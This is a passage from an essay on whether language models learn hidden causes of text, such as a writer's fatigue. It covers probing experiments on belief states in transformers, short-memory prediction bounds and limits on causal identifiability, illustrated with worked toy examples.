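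Models also represent facts that a text only implies. Andreas describes 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues on language models that processed text adventure games and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. A probe could read the objects' properties from the models' internal activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text did not mention those properties. When the researchers changed a model's representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one, the model never gave instructions for pouring it out.

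Some of this evidence concerns the author's attitude, which is closer to fatigue. Radford and colleagues made their Amazon review network write positive or negative reviews by fixing its sentiment unit at its highest or lowest value.

So a lack of labels doesn't by itself stop a model from learning hidden structure. But premise 5 makes the stronger claim that fatigue is like these other cases in every way that matters, and there are at least three reasons to doubt this.

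Text usually gives much weaker evidence of fatigue than of grammar. Every English sentence is evidence about English word order, so a model can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. Millière and Buckner describe BabyLM, a competition to train models on a small collection that includes speech to children and children's books. The winning entries did better on a standard test of syntax than models trained on trillions of words. A model is unlikely to learn about exhaustion from so little text. A grammatical error such as "the dogs barks" is clear from a single sentence, but even a whole medical note is only weak evidence of whether the doctor has had a long week.

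More data can make up for a faint signal, but as a rule of thumb, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as much data. Language models train on so much text that the need for more data alone would not rule out learning about fatigue. But it does mean that they should learn about fatigue later in training than grammar, and that a small model might never learn about it.

**Fatigue affects different people's writing differently.** Nearly everyone who writes in a language follows the same grammar because it is a convention, but there is no convention for how to write when exhausted. One person becomes terse and another rambles, and a careless typist may make more mistakes after a good night's sleep than a careful one makes after none. To detect that someone is tired, a model often needs information about how that person normally writes.

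Dialect varies between people too, but whole communities share a dialect, and someone who writes "lorry" one day will write it the next. Tiredness comes and goes, so the best evidence would be many texts by the same person at different times. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) assembled such a collection from 412 people, because an author's style and cognitive state change over months and years. But a typical training document is a single text, and its author's other writing may be elsewhere in the data under a different name or none. The model can still learn how tired people write on average, but averaging across people hides much of the effect of tiredness on each person's writing.

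The most serious difference between fatigue and structure such as grammar or topic is that haste leaves similar traces, and more text of the same kind may not help separate the two causes. A linguist can usually find the subject and verb of a sentence from the sentence alone, and anyone can see that an article is about football. But the text does not settle whether the writer was tired or in a hurry, since that is a fact about the writer's day. If tired and hurried people wrote in exactly the same way, a model could predict both kinds of writing perfectly without ever telling them apart.

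Tired and hurried people probably don't write in exactly the same way. Hurried doctors should write shorter notes, for example, but doctors with heavy workloads did not. Haste also tends to end when the deadline passes, while fatigue gets worse until the person rests. A model could in principle learn these differences, but they are fainter than the effects that fatigue and haste share. It is harder to say whether text can identify a single causal process at all.

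An author's beliefs are harder to infer from text than grammar but easier than fatigue. People can lie or joke, so an article that denies the moon landings does not prove that its author believes it. Still, a belief makes an author more likely to make particular statements, while tiredness is not tied to any particular message.

Premise 5 is therefore false as it stands. A weaker version is still defensible, namely that the lack of labels is not in itself an obstacle, but fatigue is harder to learn than grammar or topic for other reasons. The difference is smaller for frustration, since frustrated people often describe what frustrated them.

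### Writers who name their own state

The best reply to the problem of haste is that training text contains some labels for fatigue. People write "I've been up all night" or "sorry for the typos, it's 4 a.m. and the baby won't sleep". Only a small fraction of tired writers do this, but that may be enough. Andreas points out that a few dozen labelled examples greatly improved programs that tried to learn grammar from raw sentences, and suggests that a small number of documents with notes on the author's beliefs and goals might help language models in a similar way. Writers who mention that they are tired supply such notes themselves.

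The model also has to predict these remarks, and separating tiredness from haste helps it do so. After a page of slips, one writer apologises for being exhausted and another for being in a rush. A model that can tell which is more likely will have a lower loss on the apology. Once it has learned this distinction from such explanations, it may use the same internal variable when a writer gives none.

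There is evidence that a description of the author can change what a model predicts. Andreas reports an experiment that tested models on questions people on the internet often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered truthfully about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any information about the questions. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones know far more, but the result shows that a few words about a writer can be enough to change a model's predictions. A line about the writer's sleepless night could similarly change how many typos a model predicts.

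Fiction is another source of labels. The essay *What does AI writing feel like?* considers a dull passage distorted by the writer's hidden resentment, and notes that literature contains a great many simulations of this kind. A novelist may tell the reader that a character is furious and then show the character's icily polite letter. But the letter reflects the novelist's idea of how furious people write. A novelist is also unlikely to fill a tired character's diary with realistic typos, and an editor might remove any that were included.

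Self-reports are also imperfect evidence of fatigue. People mention being tired in chats and forum posts much more than in reports or contracts. "I'm tired of this" usually means that the writer is frustrated. The most exhausted writers may not notice their typos, and so may not apologise for them, while "I'm exhausted" can be an excuse for a lack of effort. So a model would learn how people write when they say they are tired, which only partly overlaps with how tired people write.

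The labels also don't make fatigue as easy to learn as other hidden structure, which often has more of them. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* proposes marking each training document clearly with its author, date and topic, and considers the objection that documents often contain this information already. Titles and headings give the topic of millions of documents. Statements about sleep are rarer, especially in writing where people try to sound professional.

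Partial labels therefore weaken the objection from haste but don't remove it. They make it plausible that a large model has some variable for tiredness, distinct from carelessness, at least for informal writing.

### How far the argument reaches

If every premise holds, the argument establishes tracking, meaning that the model has an internal estimate of how tired the writer is and uses it to predict the text. It also partly supports matching, since each trace of fatigue that a model learns to use brings its probabilities closer to those of human writers. For full matching, the model would also have to learn all the other influences on the text.

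The argument does not show that a language model learns how fatigue causally affects writing. None of the five premises covers what would happen if the writer slept. An internal variable that rises with typos and with phrases like "I've been up all night" would lower the loss even if the model could not predict how a night's sleep would change the writer's next page. A model may well have learned to predict that too, perhaps from people who describe rereading their work the next morning, but showing this would take separate evidence.

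The argument also doesn't show that a model undergoes fatigue. A person is tired before they write the first word, and the tiredness shapes the text. Andreas notes that the order is different when a model generates text, because the model starts without a commitment to any particular author and acquires one as the words accumulate. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, including their mistakes. She can reproduce those mistakes without being prone to them herself.

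## Inferring a hidden state from the sequence it produces

Researchers can't easily use real writing to test whether models learn hidden causes without labels, because nobody knows exactly how tired each writer was. They can instead build an artificial source of text with a hidden state that they control. They can then calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the state after every symbol, and check whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol encodes the same estimate.

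### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model, a simple process that produces sequences. At each step the process is in one of several states, and the state determines how likely it is to emit each symbol. After emitting a symbol, the process stays in that state or moves to another, also with fixed probabilities. A reader sees only the symbols.

The toy writer from the first section is a hidden Markov model with two states, tired and rested, and two symbols, correctly typed words and typos. It is unusually simple because the writer never changes state within a document. A more realistic version would give a rested writer a small chance of becoming tired with each word.

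A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the hidden states after reading the text so far. For the toy writer, this is one number, the probability that the writer is tired. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary that predicts the rest of the text as well as the full history does. So a reader who forgot the toy writer's first 200 words and remembered only the probability of tiredness could still predict later typos as well as a reader who remembered every word.

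### The toy writer's belief state

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before the reader sees any words, the odds that the writer is tired are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. A tired writer is twice as likely to mistype a word (2% against 1%), so each typo doubles the odds. A tired writer is slightly less likely to type a word correctly (98% against 99%), so each correct word multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

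If the first 200 words contain 6 typos, the other 194 are correct:

odds = 0.25 × 2⁶ × (0.98/0.99)¹⁹⁴ = 0.25 × 64 × 0.1395 ≈ 2.23

P(tired) = 2.23 / (1 + 2.23) ≈ 0.69

If they contain only 2 typos:

odds = 0.25 × 2² × (0.98/0.99)¹⁹⁸ = 0.25 × 4 × 0.1340 ≈ 0.134

P(tired) = 0.134 / 1.134 ≈ 0.12

The order of the typos doesn't matter, so the reader needs only the number of words and the number of typos. About 68 correct words cancel the evidence of one typo. After 3 typos in 200 words, the probability is 0.21, almost where it started.

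Large changes in the reader's belief about the hidden state only slightly change predictions of the next word. The chance that the next word is a typo is 1.2% before the reader has seen any text, 1.7% after 200 words with 6 typos, and 1.1% after 200 words with 2.

### Small networks trained on known processes

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on sequences generated by two hidden Markov models (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

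One of these, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the letter that matches its current state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. After one A, an ideal reader is 85% sure that the process is in the first state. A second A raises this to 97%. If a B follows the first A instead, the reader assigns a probability of 59% to the second state and 36% to the first.

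Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one of the three states. Together, the points form an intricate fractal, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident.

The network had four layers and read sequences of ten letters. After a million training steps, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the three probabilities in the ideal reader's belief state. A linear regression only takes weighted sums, so it could not have done much of the inference itself. It recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the predicted points clustered in the middle of the triangle instead of forming the fractal, so the regression could not produce just any shape.

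The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. The reader has to work out where each group of three begins. Some of the 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit and differ only about later ones. A network trained to predict one bit at a time mostly kept these states apart, although predicting the next bit doesn't require it. The distances between its internal representations closely followed the distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit predictions, the R² was only 0.31. No single layer held the full belief state, but all the layers together did.

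This second result matters for fatigue because knowing that a writer is tired does little to help predict the next word, but the tiredness may affect the text for pages. If a model merged contexts that give the same prediction for the next symbol, its loss would be higher later, where their predictions differ. So training a model to predict one token at a time can still reward it for keeping information about a hidden cause that changes slowly.

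These systems were tiny, though, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also showed only that the belief states were present in the network's activity. They did not test whether changing those states would change the predictions.

### How attention approximates the update

An ideal reader computes each new belief from the previous one. A transformer instead processes all the positions in a text in parallel and moves information between them by attention, which takes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens.

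*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 handle this. Attention computed a separate correction for each earlier letter, as if it were the only letter in the sequence, and added the corrections together. The influence of older letters faded at the rate at which the hidden state becomes outdated, which would be 15% per step for the version of Mess3 described above. A second component, which works on each position separately, then brought the sum close to the true belief states.

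The theory also predicted that a transformer with one attention head, meaning one set of attention weights, would do badly if the hidden state changed often enough. The evidence from each letter should then switch between positive and negative with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found this result, and found that adding a second head solved the problem.

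The toy writer should be an easier case. If we take base-2 logarithms of the odds, the calculation becomes addition. The reader starts at −2, adds 1 for each typo and subtracts about 0.015 for each correct word. After 6 typos and 194 correct words, the total is −2 + 6 − 2.84 = 1.16, and 2 to the power of 1.16 gives the same odds of 2.23. Attention can add, so a transformer can easily do this arithmetic.

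A transformer may still never reach the exact belief state. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) describes 16 networks trained on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original one. Their predictions and the accuracy of their belief states improved together, each roughly following a power law. In another network, trained for 100 times as long, the error in the belief states stopped falling late in training, rose again and then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't express the exact beliefs, so it may settle on a nearby approximation. Other types of network could do better. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) mentions earlier work in which recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learned some hidden Markov models better than transformers did.

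### From coins to natural-looking text

In the experiment closest to the toy writer, from *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence came from one coin, which landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the sequences were not labeled by coin. They trained a second network on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, then tested both networks on the same sequences from the 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 tosses, the first network needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second. The equivalent difference between two ideal readers was 2.290 bits, so the first network had gained almost exactly as much as it could from learning which coins were possible.

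The networks also made the same mistakes as an ideal reader with the same assumptions. Some had trained on more complicated sources whose rules never changed within a sequence. When Feder and Urbanke changed the rules partway through, an ideal reader who assumed they were fixed should have lost an extra 0.345 bits per token by the end of the test. The network lost an extra 0.350. This suggests that a model trained mostly on documents whose author's state stays constant might be slow to adjust its predictions when a writer tires halfway through.

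In a harder task, each token stood for a pair of hidden symbols, and the code linking tokens to pairs was different in every sequence. The two-layer networks did slightly worse than an ideal reader who ignored the pairs. Networks with eight layers and more training came close to an ideal reader who knew about the pairs. Relative to a predictor given the exact source, these networks lost 0.040 bits per token and the ideal reader lost 0.038. A small network's failure to find a hidden cause is therefore weak evidence about whether a large one can find it.

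Real writers also have many hidden states at once, such as being tired, annoyed, in a hurry and writing about football. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences that combined five hidden processes. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The network's activity varied along about 11 dimensions, so it had learned to track the processes separately, although nothing in the tokens showed that there were five processes. This makes it more plausible that a large model could keep an estimate of tiredness alongside thousands of other things.

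Tracking causes separately makes predictions worse when the causes are linked through their evidence. When Shai and colleagues added noise that linked the processes in this way, the networks still began with separate estimates, despite the worse predictions, and only gradually learned more. Tiredness and haste are presumably linked like this. A page full of slips makes both more likely, and an apology for rushing should then make tiredness less likely again. A model with separate estimates could fail to lower its estimate of tiredness after the apology.

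None of these sequences look like prose. To get closer, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, steered a language model by adding a direction to its internal activity while it wrote ordinary-looking documents. Jerpelea used eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. Only one was active at a time, and at each token there was a 5% chance of switching to one of its neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter network from scratch on 400,000 of these documents.

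A linear read-out of the new network's activity identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text would be right 76.2% of the time. For the full belief state, the read-out had an R² of 0.49. Some of this success comes from ordinary features of English, because a read-out from a network trained on unsteered text also identified the direction more often than chance, though it predicted the belief state poorly. Still, this is the best evidence here that a network can learn to track an unlabelled cause that is mixed in with everything else in a text.

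There is much less evidence from models trained on real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model, for groups of internal features arranged like belief states, with one corner for each hidden state. It found 13 candidates. But features can form such a shape by coincidence, without the position inside it helping to predict anything. In 3 of the groups, position near the corners was clearly more informative than any single feature, and in 4, position in the interior was. Even if some of these groups are real belief states, we would still not know what the hidden states are.

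### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can succeed even if the model never inferred the hidden state. Because researchers train the probe on the right answers, it may learn to infer the state itself from information about the text.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) devised a way to control for this. They used a language model trained on a million short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training example gave the robot's starting position, its final position and the actions in between, but none of the intermediate positions. They then trained probes on the model's activity to predict those intermediate positions, the direction the robot was facing and whether it faced a rock.

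For comparison, they trained the same probes to read the states of an imaginary world in which the actions had swapped meanings. For example, "turn right" made the robot turn left. This task is just as hard, but learning it would not have helped the model in training. A probe that computed the states itself, instead of reading them from the model, should have been equally accurate for both worlds.

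The probes did better on the real world than on the imaginary one, so the model had learned something about the hidden positions. But this advantage was much smaller than the raw scores. At steps where some training programs had ended, the most powerful probe was correct about 51% of the time on the real world, about 15 percentage points more than on the imaginary one. At steps where none had ended, it was correct about 58% of the time, but the advantage was only about 7 points. So a fatigue probe could score higher without the model having learned more about fatigue.

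This control is hard to apply to fatigue, because it requires an alternative world in which tired people write differently than they do in ours. The robot's position is also easier to infer than a writer's fatigue, because the starting position and the actions determine it exactly.

A language model may contain information that it doesn't use. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave sequences from hidden Markov models to language models already trained on ordinary text. They could read the ideal belief states from the activity of Qwen-3-1.7B. To test whether the model used these belief states, they replaced part of its activity with activity from a different sequence and checked whether its prediction changed to match.

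The case most like fatigue is a hidden state that changes slowly and leaves only noisy evidence. In this case, the belief state was readable in the earliest layers, but replacing it changed the predictions only in later layers. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief state was readable but the replacements failed entirely. Similarly, changing the estimate of the author in Andreas's encyclopedia network changed the text it produced, but that was a much simpler case.

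Dai and colleagues also compared several methods that the models might be using. Of these, a statistic computed from only the last few symbols had the strongest influence on predictions. A small transformer they trained on a single hidden Markov model learned almost exactly the best linear rule for predicting from the last eight symbols. They conclude that language models rely on short-window approximations, even where combining evidence over a longer stretch would lower the loss.

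This is the strongest evidence here against tracking. It doesn't contradict the Mess3 results, because those networks read only ten letters at a time, so a rule based on the last eight letters would look much like a belief state. But inferring a slowly changing cause such as tiredness requires evidence from hundreds of words.

### What a weak cause is worth

The most serious objection is that tiredness may affect text so little that a model gains almost nothing by tracking it. For the toy writer, we can calculate the gain exactly.

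Suppose one predictor always gives typos their average probability of 1.2%, while another is told whether the writer is tired. The average loss from predicting an event with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives H(1%) = 0.08079 bits, H(2%) = 0.14144 bits and H(1.2%) = 0.09378 bits. The writer is rested 80% of the time, so knowing the state saves:

0.09378 − (0.8 × 0.08079 + 0.2 × 0.14144) = 0.09378 − 0.09292 ≈ 0.00086 bits per word

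The best model in the comparison by Tan, Li and Shen needed about 0.60 bits per byte for news, or roughly 3.5 bits per word. The saving is about 1/4,000 of that.

There is also a limit for the whole document. An ideal reader who isn't told the state can work it out gradually from the typos. Being told it at the start saves this reader only what there was to find out, which is the entropy of the state itself:

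H(20%) = 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.8 × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.72 bits

However long the document is, the total saving for an ideal reader can't exceed 0.72 bits.

A language model that tracks tiredness gains little over one that always predicts the average rate in short documents, but much more in long ones. In a document of 200 words, knowing the state from the start would reduce total prediction loss by 0.17 bits. But the model has to infer the state from those same words, and its early uncertainty adds back about 0.15 bits, so tracking saves only about 0.02 bits. Over 5,000 words, tracking saves at least 3.5 bits, because the benefit of knowing the state keeps growing while the loss from having to infer it never exceeds 0.72 bits.

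Real fatigue may leave an even weaker signal than the toy writer's. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan's classifier for doctors' notes had an AUC of 60%. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it got about 0.02 bits of information about the doctor's workload from each note, compared with about 0.15 bits from the toy writer's typos in 200 words. The notes could contain more information than that simple classifier extracted, but nobody has shown how much.

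The experiments on small networks used far stronger signals than the toy writer's tiredness. One toss of the 20% or 80% coin gives 0.28 bits about which coin it is, more than 300 times what one word gives about the toy writer's state. Jerpelea's planted variable contributed roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits per token, around 100 times as much as the toy writer's word. So these experiments show that networks can learn to track hidden causes, but not that they would track one as faint as the toy writer's tiredness. A useful next experiment would weaken the planted variable step by step to find when the network stops tracking it.

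### Predicting well with a short memory

The objection also applies to strong causes if they leave evidence in the recent text. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that a predictor can do well on average using only recent observations.

Let I be the information that the past of a sequence carries about its future, in bits. Compare an ideal predictor that uses the whole past with the best predictor that uses only the last L symbols. The theorem states that:

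average extra loss of the short-memory predictor ≤ I / L

The reason is that when older text would have helped to predict the next symbol, that symbol reveals something about the older text. The symbol then becomes part of the recent text that the short-memory predictor can use. Over any L consecutive symbols, the extra surprise from not having the older text adds up to at most I bits, because the older text contains only I bits of information about what follows. The average per symbol is therefore at most I/L.

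For a hidden Markov model with n states, I is at most log₂ n. Suppose tiredness had eight levels and everything else in the text were independent from word to word. That would limit I to 3 bits, and a predictor that used only the last 300 words would come within 0.01 bits per word of the ideal, whether a writer stayed tired for a page or a whole book.

The theorem adds little for the toy writer. I is at most 0.72 bits, so the theorem guarantees that a predictor with a memory of 1,000 words loses at most 0.00072 bits per word. But a predictor that ignores tiredness completely loses only 0.00086 bits per word.

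A low average loss doesn't prove that a model tracks a hidden cause. A predictor could get very close to the ideal loss by looking up which words tend to follow the last few hundred words, without representing the writer's state.

The theorem still allows short-memory predictors to track a hidden state. For example, the number of typos in the last 1,000 words is a reasonable estimate of the toy writer's tiredness. A model that predicted from this count would be tracking tiredness, even though it ignored the rest of the document.

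### Why a model might track a weak cause anyway

The theorem describes the best possible predictor with a short memory, but a model would have to learn that predictor from data. The simplest method is to record what follows every possible sequence of L symbols, and the data this needs grows exponentially with L. Even when L is 2, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion combinations of two tokens and the one that follows them, while Llama 2 trained on only 2 trillion tokens. Most combinations never occur in real text, but a table for the last 300 words would still need far too much data. A hidden Markov model with n states and a vocabulary of d symbols has only around n² + nd parameters, so learning a compact state could take much less data.

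A compact state can still be hard to find. Sharan and colleagues also proved that, if certain computational problems are as hard as conjectured, no efficient method can predict some hidden Markov models well without exponentially more data. Those cases rely on patterns in which changing a single symbol can reverse the answer. Fatigue differs because one typo more or less barely changes the evidence for it. Sharan and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that processes that tolerate this kind of noise might be learnable from much less data.

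The toy writer makes only typos, but real tiredness probably has several effects. With twenty independent markers, each as informative as typos, knowing the writer's state would save about 0.017 bits per word, and an ideal reader would be fairly sure of the state after about a hundred words. There are two reasons for caution. Markers that tend to occur together add less information than independent ones, and the classifier for the doctors' notes found only a weak signal even though it combined many features.

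Training sets are so large that small savings add up. Two trillion tokens are about 1.5 trillion words. Even if they all came in 200-word documents by the toy writer, where tracking helps very little, tracking would save more than 100 million bits in total. The rule needs only two counts and a few constants, which would fit in a few thousand bits, so tracking would save far more bits than the rule takes up.

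But training adjusts the model after each small batch of text rather than comparing totals, and in any one batch the benefit of tracking tiredness may be much smaller than the random variation from everything else. Over many batches, the random variation should average out while the small benefit accumulates. Whether this happens before training ends probably depends on the model's size and the signal's strength, and the experiments above don't settle it for a signal this weak.

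Finally, both the loss and the theorem average over all words, while a hidden cause may matter a lot in a few places. Suppose 1 in 20 tired writers ends a document with an apology for being exhausted, but only 1 in 1,000 rested writers does. A model that did not use the typos as evidence would give the apology a probability of about 1.1%. After 6 typos in 200 words, a model that used them would put the probability of tiredness at 0.69 and the probability of the apology at about 3.5%. When the apology appears, the second model saves about 1.7 bits, nearly 80 times what it saves on average by tracking typos through the 200 words before it.

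Sharan and colleagues similarly note that a predictor can score well on a story, on average, by getting common words right without tracking the plot. They suggest testing predictors at selected points or giving more weight to rare words. To find out whether a model tracks fatigue, researchers could measure its loss on the apology, or on the sentence where a tired writer loses track of what they were saying, rather than over the whole document.

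## Why the same text can come from different causal processes

A model that correctly expected a tired writer's apology would have some estimate of the writer's state. It could still be wrong about what would happen if the writer took a nap. The argument against models learning causes such as fatigue depends on this gap, and it runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model only for matching the surface distribution, meaning the probabilities of the word sequences people write, whatever produced them.
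2. Several causal processes can produce the same surface distribution.
3. When they do, nothing in the training objective favours the true process over the others.
4. Therefore a model can match human text without having learned what causes it.

The training loss has no term for the process that produced the text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that next-token training therefore mainly teaches a model which tokens occur near each other, rather than the rules by which one state leads to the next.

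The claim that several processes can produce the same text is trivially true. Strange Loop Canon's essay *Epicycles All The Way Down*, which defends a version of this argument, points out that for any finite pattern, infinitely many programs would print it. But most of those programs are extremely long, so a learner with any preference for simplicity would ignore them. The argument is stronger when the rival processes are about equally simple.

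### Two stories about typos

Imagine that half of all pages contain typos, half have short sentences, and the two traits tend to go together.

In story A, a hidden state such as tiredness is present half the time. When it is present, typos and short sentences each appear on a page with a probability of 0.8. When it is absent, each appears with a probability of 0.2. Neither trait affects the other.

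In story B, typos themselves make short sentences more likely, perhaps because writers who notice their mistakes become cautious. There is no hidden state, and half of all pages have typos at random. The probability of short sentences is 0.68 on pages with typos and 0.32 on pages without.

The two stories give the same share of pages with both traits:

Story A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

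Story B: 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34

The stories also give the same shares of pages with neither trait (0.34), with typos only (0.16) and with short sentences only (0.16). A model could train on a billion such pages and match these shares perfectly, and its loss would be the same whichever story was true.

Now a proofreader corrects every typo before the writer notices it. In story A, the proofreader doesn't change the hidden state, so short sentences still occur 50% of the time. In story B, no typos are left to cause short sentences, so short sentences occur only 32% of the time.

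When a page just happens to have no typos, the probability of short sentences is 0.32 in both stories. In story A, the lack of typos is evidence that the hidden state is absent, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A model that treated a proofread page like a naturally clean one would therefore give the correct probability in story B but not in story A.

More markers of tiredness can't by themselves show which story is true, because some version of story B, with each marker depending on the ones before it, fits any set of frequencies. But with n markers, story A needs 2n + 1 numbers, while the most general version of story B needs 2ⁿ − 1. For two markers, story A needs 5 numbers and story B needs 3, so story B is simpler even if story A is true. For twenty markers, story A needs 41 and the general version of story B needs more than a million.

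A network that favors compact solutions would therefore tend to find the hidden state when there are many markers. This is a good reply to the argument, but the preference has to come from the network and the way it trains, because the objective scores both explanations equally given unlimited text.

### Fatigue or haste

Even a compact hidden variable can be ambiguous. If we keep every number in story A but rename the hidden state from fatigue to haste, the frequencies stay the same because the name isn't used to calculate them.

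The two versions differ only in their predictions about interventions. If the state is fatigue, a night's sleep cuts the share of pages with typos from 50% to 20%, while a later deadline leaves it at 50%. If the state is haste, a later deadline reduces typos but sleep doesn't. A model could track the state by estimating it as well as possible on every page, yet contain no information that determines which remedy would work.

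Even if a model learned to distinguish real fatigue from real haste by subtle differences, it would still need to learn what affects each one.

### Observing and intervening

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possible value for it. In the example, the share of pages with typos is identifiable from text, but the proofreader's effect is not, because effects of 50% and 32% both fit everything in the text.

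The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, make the division precise. For the tired writer, the questions might be:

- Seeing: how common are short sentences on pages without typos?
- Doing: how common would they be if someone removed the typos?
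- Imagining: would this particular page have had typos if its writer had slept?

Even an experiment cannot directly show whether fatigue affected a particular page, because nobody can write the same page for the first time both tired and rested.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a process by a list of variables and a rule that computes each variable from its causes and some chance factors. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the others alone, as the proofreader does by setting typos to zero. The researchers prove that, for almost every such process, observations alone cannot answer some questions about interventions. "Almost every" means that a process drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Using a different method, Ibeling and Icard (2021) similarly show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that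 causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of processes, a mathematical term for a negligibly small set.

A larger network doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) build causal models out of neural networks and prove that these networks can represent any process of this kind, but that the limit on learning from observations still applies. So a network may be flexible enough to express the true process, fit the observations perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. Xia and colleagues quote Pearl as saying that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions" if they have only observations and no causal model.

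These theorems show that observations don't guarantee the right answer, but a model may still find it. They also concern a learner that assumes nothing about the process. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, because much of the work in their field is about which modest assumptions make causal conclusions possible. In the typo example, knowing that writers don't notice their typos as they write would be enough, because it rules out story B.

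### What next-token prediction can identify

Under some conditions, a model trained to predict the next token does recover the hidden causes of a text, even if not their effects. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that a model with the right next-token probabilities has an internal representation of roughly this form:

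representation ≈ A × (log probabilities of the concepts, given the text) + b

Here A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. This would help explain why simple linear probes can often read hidden variables from a network's activity.

The approximation is good only if the text nearly determines the concepts. The shortfall, ε, is one minus the probability of the most likely combination of concepts given the text. If the toy writer from earlier sections makes 6 typos in 200 words, the probability that the writer is tired is 0.69, so ε is 0.31, which is far from zero. The theorem is therefore more informative about topic than about fatigue. It also allows any pattern of causation among the concepts, so recovering them does not show which causes which.

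The data also don't determine how a model stores the information it needs. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that the best possible token prediction requires only a sufficient summary of the text so far, and that linear regression can identify this summary only up to a reversible recoding. For example, a network could store the toy writer's tiredness as a probability, odds or log odds and make the same predictions.

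Estimating a hidden state and learning how it responds to an action are separate problems. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict what will happen after each possible action, like those robots use to plan. A model that isn't given the actions learns only the average outcome of whatever people usually do. Even with the actions, it can fail if people in the same state nearly always act the same way. For example, if every exhausted writer took a nap and no rested writer did, no amount of text could separate the effect of the nap from the effect of the exhaustion.

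Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of system, a model can make large errors about unusual actions even when its ordinary prediction error is small. These errors can be larger when people in the same state vary less in their actions. So the most useful documents for learning about naps would come from equally tired people, some who napped and some who kept writing.

### Orbits without gravity

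Nobody can check a language model's account of fatigue against the true process, because nobody knows the true process in enough detail. With planets, researchers can. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, which is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

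F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

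The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They also used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's output. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they ran the same search on the output of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

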